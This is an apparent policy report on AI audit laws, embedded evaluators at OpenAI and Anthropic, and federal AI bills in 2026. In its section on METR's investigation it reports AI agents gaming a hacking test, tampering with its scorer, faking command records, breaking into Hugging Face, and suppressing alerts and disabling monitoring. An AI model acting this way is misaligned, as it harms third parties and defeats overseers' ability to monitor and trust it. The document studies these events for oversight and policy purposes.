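California came close to requiring audits a year before Illinois did. One draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and sent the results to the attorney general, but the final law left this out. *SB 813* (2026), a July staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists similar provisions that were dropped from bills on health care AI and companion chatbots.

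The analysis quotes a possible explanation from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups, which had opposed AB 1405. They described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, resources and rules of professional conduct. They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who would face consequences for misconduct. The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may do them.

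If that is right, the two laws are a sensible first step, because a later law could require audits from a profession that already has rules. But AB 1405 only partly meets the trade groups' demands, since it provides a registry and penalties for misconduct but no test of competence. A profession is also hard to build without customers. Illinois instead created the demand first, which may bring more auditors into the field but leaves developers to judge who is competent.

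The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a trade group's letter to the state Senate, opposed an earlier version of the registry bill. The Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of SB 813 that would have had a seven-member commission write safety standards. It argued that seven people could not have enough expertise to cover every use of AI from health care to transportation, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists. Legislators dropped the commission, and the final law instead requires the agency to hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

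Audits would be expensive if every state had its own standards. To avoid this, California's SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable, and to accept work an auditor has already done for a similar purpose. An audit done for Illinois might therefore also be usable in California, if it met California's criteria.

Newsom also asked a group of experts about making embedded evaluators compulsory, and they were due to report in November 2026. Such a requirement would give evaluators the legal access that SB 813 and AB 1405 do not provide.

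### Virginia's study

Virginia was the first state to act, but its legislation did the least. As introduced, its Senate bill would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP (2026), a site that tracks Virginia politics. In February a committee replaced the licensing scheme with a study (Virginia Senate, *Senate Bill No. 384*, 2026). The governor approved the matching House bill on April 8. Fathom (2026) called the result "landmark AI governance legislation" in a press release.

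A Virginia law in the General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires a legislative commission to consider whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) is feasible. The commission must examine whether the relevant risks can be measured, how well current methods of checking safeguards work, and what other states do. If it recommends a framework, it must also consider whether licensing would work and which agency could run it. A budget amendment approved in committee provided $25,000 for the study, which was due on November 1, 2026. The law does not require audits or authorize fines.

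### The laws compared

Virginia's law gives evaluators none of the five levels of power, so the table leaves it out.

| | Illinois Act | New York bills | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo an audit | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Large frontier developers, yearly | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The developer | The developer, from accredited verifiers only after 2028 | The client, if it wants an assessment | The client, from registered auditors only after 2028 |
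| Main independence rules | No financial interest on either side; no pay by results | No pay by results; no financial stakes at first, then accreditation rules | No pay by results; no control by the client | No conflicting interests; no auditing of own work; limits on former employees of the client |
| What the auditor may see | All materials reasonably necessary | The same, with details set by regulation | Whatever the client agrees to | Whatever the client agrees to |
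| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report from the developer | A summary from the verifier | No required findings | A list of auditors, but no required findings |
| What follows a bad finding | The attorney general may sue if the developer broke the Act | The attorney general may sue if the developer broke the law | No set consequence | The auditor suggests remedies, but the client has no duty to adopt them |
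| Who can seek a fine from the developer | The attorney general: up to $1 million, then $3 million | The attorney general: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law |
| The auditor's level of power | Access by law | Access by law, plus a duty to publish | Access by agreement | Access by agreement |

Because a public official brings each case and a court decides it, these laws avoid most of the constitutional problems that the horse racing authority has had. But this also means that even the worst finding has no effect on the developer's right to release a model.

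### Support from the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law probably adds little burden for them, because both already publish frameworks under California law and work with outside evaluators, and the fines are small for companies of their size.

Anthropic has asked for more than Illinois requires. In 2024 it expected the law to require third-party testing eventually, but thought it was too early to say what the tests should be. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the committee's analysis, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wrote that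 a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model falls short of high safety standards.

Anthropic's policy framework, published with the essay, would also give evaluators rights that the Illinois Act does not expressly give auditors. Evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models and could expect reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish their own reviews, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk, and would be mostly free to write what they liked as long as they protected confidential information.

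## An outside investigation and evaluators inside the companies, July to November 2026

In the week after Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, 2026, and then let METR investigate part of it, although no law required this. By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies for weeks or months, which let outsiders see much more but gave them no more authority.

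### What OpenAI let METR investigate

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI ran each agent in its own isolated environment, so they should not have been able to reach each other or another company's servers.

A week after the disclosure, METR called for developers to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, preferably with independent researchers, The Decoder reported. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but in this case its team got six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days, and OpenAI invited the team back twice because the first data was too limited. Two of the three investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

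OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their raw written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13. According to METR, the agreement ruled out several questions:

- Had OpenAI's safeguards worked?
- How much had the agents compromised?
- Had OpenAI investigated properly, and would its planned fixes help?
- What had happened earlier, when agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May?
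- What had happened after July 13, when agents were still compromising OpenAI's own systems?

The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that METR couldn't, for example, change the agents' instructions and see whether they still misbehaved.

### What METR found

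About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within four hours of starting to work together, they found a way to cheat on any task in the test.

The agents could then have submitted their answers, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail any agent that had clearly cheated. They spent days trying to disguise the cheating or tamper with the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. METR also estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs in the test could not be hacked in the intended way, which left many agents with no honest way to succeed.

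In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately faked records of what their commands had done. METR describes the fakes it saw as simple trials that were easy to notice, and it did not see agents successfully alter the original logs that week. Agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, since their target was the scorer.

That last finding is somewhat reassuring, because an agent that games a test is easier to deal with than one that hides from its supervisors. But METR had so little time that it relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. In at least one case, the model reading the transcript failed to say that an agent's behavior was plainly deceptive. The investigators caught that mistake but may have missed others.

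OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on METR's work. METR had not seen the report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. An outside investigation can therefore make a company's account seem better verified than it is.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of endangering it by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the attorney general's office began investigating after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable".

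There is no clear sign that the state built its case on METR's findings. If it had, this would be the best example so far of a private evaluator's work leading to enforcement by someone else. The main allegations in news reports rest on OpenAI's own disclosures. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

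OpenAI, by contrast, cited outside work in its defense. Its spokesperson listed the publication of "independent reports" among the steps the company had taken since the incident, Boone reports.

METR's report would probably have been of limited use to California anyway. It could help establish how many agents took part and why. But the state's main complaint is about missing safeguards, which METR had agreed not to assess.

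California had legal powers that METR lacked, but still struggled to get information from OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

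If California's account is right, METR got far more by agreement than the state got by subpoena. A company has more reason to be open with an evaluator who can't sue it, so developers might share less with evaluators who gained enforcement powers. But an attorney general can ask a court to order the company to produce the missing records, while METR had to accept whatever OpenAI decided.

### The September pledges

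In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A passage quoted in Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for other companies.

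OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators. The White House accord contains a looser promise from Anthropic and OpenAI to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

The Hugging Face break-in was a good argument for embedding evaluators. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The agents were also using an internal model, which an ordinary outside tester might never have seen.

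Embedding can also be safer than sending sensitive material to an evaluator. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Still, a developer would have good reason not to send an unreleased model to a small nonprofit if the nonprofit's staff could test it inside the company.

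### METR's team at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The report adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

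METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. These evaluators get less access than METR and have narrower rights to publish.

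METR began an unusually deep assessment of Anthropic on August 12, before Amodei's pledge. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had interviewed only one employee for its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report.

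The question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate depends a lot on the comparison:

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
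| The same index under other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure of this.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, and speeding up competitors might itself be dangerous. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

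For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than in the terms it announced in October. October's narrower categories might have let METR publish more, but much of the information that would help a competitor may also count as details of how Anthropic builds its models.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessment had raised concerns about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people in the field were calling for regulation. They based those calls on the assessment's conclusion, though they couldn't see the best evidence for it.

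### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its program on November 16. OpenAI had already let a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its own agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses.

The new program has four evaluators, and each has a different job:

- **Apollo Research** is to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months.
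- **METR** is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that OpenAI's own monitors missed. The two organizations have also provisionally agreed on another test of those monitors.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, studies what happens inside a model as it works. It is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

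Goodfire is more like a contractor than an auditor, because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but also notes a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

The table compares the terms at both companies. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

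| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Redaction | Delay | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Anthropic can't block publication | Its own assessments, with comments on redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Attempts by models to subvert controls | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may ask for one | Two reports, with limits on what employees said |
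| METR at OpenAI | One large training run at first | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Confidential information | OpenAI may ask for one | Its own findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may ask for one | One report, on released models only |
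| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems in training runs | The internal workings of models | Confidential information | OpenAI may ask for one | Some findings as the work progresses |

OpenAI had said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before an evaluator published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that a company's public statement was wrong.

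The rules on talking to employees are the most unusual part. OpenAI has a list of employees Apollo may speak with. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

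The confirmation rule could keep Apollo from publishing an employee's misunderstanding as fact. But an employee who wants to report a serious problem may not want the company to know about the conversation first. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to speak with employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks conversations with staff help evaluators discover what they have overlooked.

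OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak with more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the program plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but falls well short of Altman's promise. His assessment seems right. Transluce, one of the evaluators, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

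### How the terms compare with outside proposals

Six days after Altman's promise, an association of evaluators had published an open letter on what embedding should involve. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. They have no other significant business with the developer, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
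2. Developers use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as security and customers' data.
4. Developers can't retaliate over an unflattering finding, and evaluators have funding they would keep after one.
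5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Anthropic's terms for METR come close to meeting the third and fifth conditions. OpenAI does well on the second because it chose four evaluators with different specialties, but none of them has the access that the fifth requires. OpenAI's right to redact "other non-public information" from Transluce's report is much broader than the letter would allow.

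Transluce's chief executive had signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted terms that didn't meet the letter's conditions. Transluce may have been right to accept, since a limited look at OpenAI's tests is better than none. But as long as the developer can walk away, the evaluators' minimum conditions are negotiable in practice.

The fourth condition is hard to enforce even with a good contract, because a developer could replace an evaluator that criticized it and say it wanted different expertise.

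GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out seven questions that any arrangement has to answer. Transluce published enough detail to show how its pilot answers them:

- **Scope:** the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training.
- **Information gathering:** selected tests, transcripts and safety documents, plus Transluce's own tests on the available models. Transluce can ask for more, and will publish what OpenAI refused.
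- **Duration:** six weeks.
- **Timing:** from early December 2026. The two organizations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.
- **Terms of engagement:** no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff.
- **Disclosure:** a public report with redactions, and a complete version for the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
- **Escalation:** disputes go to OpenAI's executives and the same committee, which Transluce can also approach directly.

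Giving the board committee the complete report is valuable because the committee supervises OpenAI's managers and will still see anything important they redact. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap, because an internal model did most of the damage in July. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

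GovAI wants embedded assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. It would start with three areas: how a developer monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots partly cover monitoring and alignment, but they last only weeks or months, so a developer could begin its riskiest training run just after the evaluators left. Amodei's pledge of ongoing access would avoid this if Anthropic keeps to it.

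### Turning access into evidence

An evaluator with a desk, a laptop and every document it asks for may still not know whether a model is safe. The access has to help answer a specific question, and the evaluator needs to know what answer would count against the company.

Apollo has designed its OpenAI pilot around this problem. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will look at training, evaluations, internal use and the detectability of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's announcement turns these into four claims for Apollo to test:

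1. Training did not reward models for subverting controls.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not make models try it.
3. Models have not tried it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about it, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

Apollo could disprove any of these claims with one good counterexample. If it found a training task in which a model earned a higher score by switching off a monitor, the first claim would be false, and OpenAI would know which task to fix. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports often dealt with vaguer questions, such as whether a survey was good enough evidence.

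The claims are much harder to confirm, and the second and third depend partly on the fourth. If a model can plan something without leaving readable traces, a search that finds no attempts is weak evidence that there were none. Apollo will also work from models and training data that OpenAI has selected, so if it finds no problems, that may not hold for the rest. Its reports are to list the questions it couldn't assess, which should make these gaps easier to see.

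There is some reason to expect problems with the first claim. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can come to prioritize a grader's preferences over users' requests. The agents in the Hugging Face case were similarly focused on the scorer.

### Whether METR is independent

METR is the only evaluator with a team inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so doubts about its independence affect much of the new system. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, raised most of these doubts in an essay on September 16.

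METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, though METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens (units of model use). Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so a gift of them is worth real money. The Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 worth at OpenAI's list prices.

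That is a large sum, but METR used the tokens to read OpenAI's transcripts and can't easily use such tokens to pay salaries. METR also has roughly $71 million in new commitments, so it is unlikely to soften a report to keep receiving tokens. Its dependence on access is more serious, because only Anthropic can let it examine Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic's own standard says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and METR has trouble meeting the operational requirement.

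Gyges also traces some of METR's money back to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI safety, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges writes that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving but received $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at the research institute RAND. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

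The personal ties are harder to dismiss. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Several prominent METR employees previously held senior roles at Coefficient Giving. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants.

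Part of the explanation is that few people can do this work, and many of them have known each other for years. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at a frontier developer might leave evaluators who don't understand the models. But METR could keep people with close personal ties off particular assessments, and Gyges suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. OpenAI's program includes disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods to deal with the same problem.

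Gyges also objects that METR is too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Six people with good access can probably examine a few important questions well, but they can't watch everything the company does. The new funding should let METR hire more people, if it can find them.

Gyges is most persuasive about authority. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement, so Amodei's comparison is accurate about evaluators working inside the company but not about their powers. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the company's promise not to veto reports answers part of the criticism.

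METR's record is the best reply to the charge that it is too friendly, but the record is ambiguous. In November METR said publicly that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds, which an evaluator unwilling to criticize the company would not have said. Yet METR has agreed with Anthropic in every review that the overall risk was low. This could be because the risk really was low or because METR was reluctant to upset its friends.

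A second team with the same access could help tell these apart by repeating some of METR's work, as the engineering colleges did with Gujarat's pollution auditors. Readers can't do it themselves while Anthropic redacts most of the best evidence. OpenAI's program has four evaluators, but they are working on different questions, so for now none is checking another's answers.

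## Federal bills and the White House accord, June to December 2026

A federal agency could provide the second check that METR's work lacks, but the US government's own AI evaluators also need the developers' permission. Members of Congress proposed several ways to change this in 2026, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. The White House relied on companies' promises instead. In September six companies signed an accord with President Trump that included a promise to use outside auditors, and in December they agreed to hire them by the end of the year.

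### What federal evaluators can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In 2024, it began testing models before their release, under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On May 5, 2026, it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that CAISI staff can test these companies' models for national security risks, including in classified settings.

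CAISI has the second level of power, access by agreement. It can't require a developer to submit a model, fix a fault or delay a release.

Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2. It gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic intelligence. Officials were to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order gave NIST only a consulting role and didn't mention CAISI.

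Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use it to find out whether a model was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days end when those partners get the model. News reports usually say they end at the model's release, so the government might see the model somewhat earlier than the reports suggest.

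The original plan was for 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Thirty days is probably enough for a good set of hacking tests, since the UK institute's automated tests take one or two weeks. It would not be enough to review a whole company, as METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn took eleven weeks.

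The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but didn't publish it. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explained that the government doesn't "broadcast" every unclassified document. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington on August 4 to review the current draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to regulating such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

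Keeping the test itself secret makes sense because developers could train their models to do well on a published test, and some of the tasks might help attackers. Neither reason explains why the government would hide the rules on confidentiality or on who gets early access. Unless a developer or an official discloses this, the public can't tell whether a new model was covered, whether the government tested it, or how it did.

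### How the government stopped two models in June

The June order specifies that this part of it does not authorize a compulsory license for releasing AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power to demand, in a letter to Anthropic, that the company get an export license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls the step unprecedented and notes that it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

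Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, presumably because it could not quickly separate American users from foreign ones. The government worked with Anthropic on the models' security and withdrew the controls about three weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

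So the federal government can already take a model off the market, which is the fifth level of power. But export controls are a poor way to regulate safety. They limit who can have a model, so they don't help much if the danger comes from American users or the model itself. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, and US law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review.

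In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The episode also makes the voluntary arrangements less voluntary than they look. DW reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. A company that gets such a request now knows what could happen if it refuses. William O. Douglas's image of a shotgun behind the door fits this situation, except that stockbrokers in the 1930s could read the law that the SEC would enforce.

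### Who would test and who could stop a release

Four proposals in Congress would have gone further than the June order. They differ mainly in who would evaluate a model and whether anyone could block it.

**The Great American AI Act**, a bipartisan House draft from early June, relies the most on private evaluators of any of the proposals. The federal government would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). The draft would also stop states from enforcing conflicting AI laws for three years, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). If Congress had passed it in late 2026, that period would have included January 2028, when Illinois's audit requirement starts, and the law might have suspended that requirement. The private nondelegation doctrine would matter more here than for the other proposals, especially if an IVO's refusal could keep a model off the market.

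In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the government do the evaluating itself. The bill, S. 2938, would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part and give the department what it needed, which could include a model's weights and training data. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, whereas Illinois caps the total penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

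That would give the government the third level of power, access by law, with serious penalties for refusing. Developers would have to submit their models for testing, but they could still release a model that did badly. The results would mainly help Congress write permanent rules.

Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board and require developers to give the federal government access to a model 45 days before its release. The government would get up to 15 more days than under the June order, and developers could no longer decline.

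**The Senate negotiators' draft.** The most powerful version came from talks between John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on its terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

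By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, and Cruz's committee oversees the department that houses CAISI. The rules for court challenges would also matter a lot. A developer could lose months of sales to a mistaken decision if its model stayed off the market during the case, but leaving the model on sale might allow harm before the judges ruled.

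| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Main federal power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Private IVOs | Licensing the IVOs | Stalled in the House over state laws |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Compulsory testing, with daily fines for refusal | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Warner bill | Federal evaluators | Access 45 days before release | Blocked in the Senate on September 29 |
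| Senate negotiators' draft | Undecided | Blocking a release | Talks at a standstill in late September |

### Why the bills stalled

The break-in at Hugging Face and public warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI employees made legislation seem more likely for a few weeks. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, were promoting a comprehensive bill, the Frontier Act, and two others had a bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems.

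House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump were less interested. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Johnson planned no action before the November election and warned against smothering innovation. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax".

On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar had no agreement. Cruz said he was frustrated and thought any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election. The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected (*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, Belmore, 2026). Trump also signed his accord with the companies that day.

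A single objection can block a request for unanimous consent, so the defeat of Warner's bill doesn't show how many senators opposed it. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and any of these would also have had to get past Johnson and Trump. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### What the companies signed

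The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to use Trump's preferred term for AI, fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

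1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. **An internal team.** Its job is to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside check.** An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
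4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the process, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure the company deals with what they find.

Banks organize risk control in a similar way, but government supervisors can punish them if all four layers fail. The accord has no equivalent supervisors. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The text states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but does not specify when or which ones.

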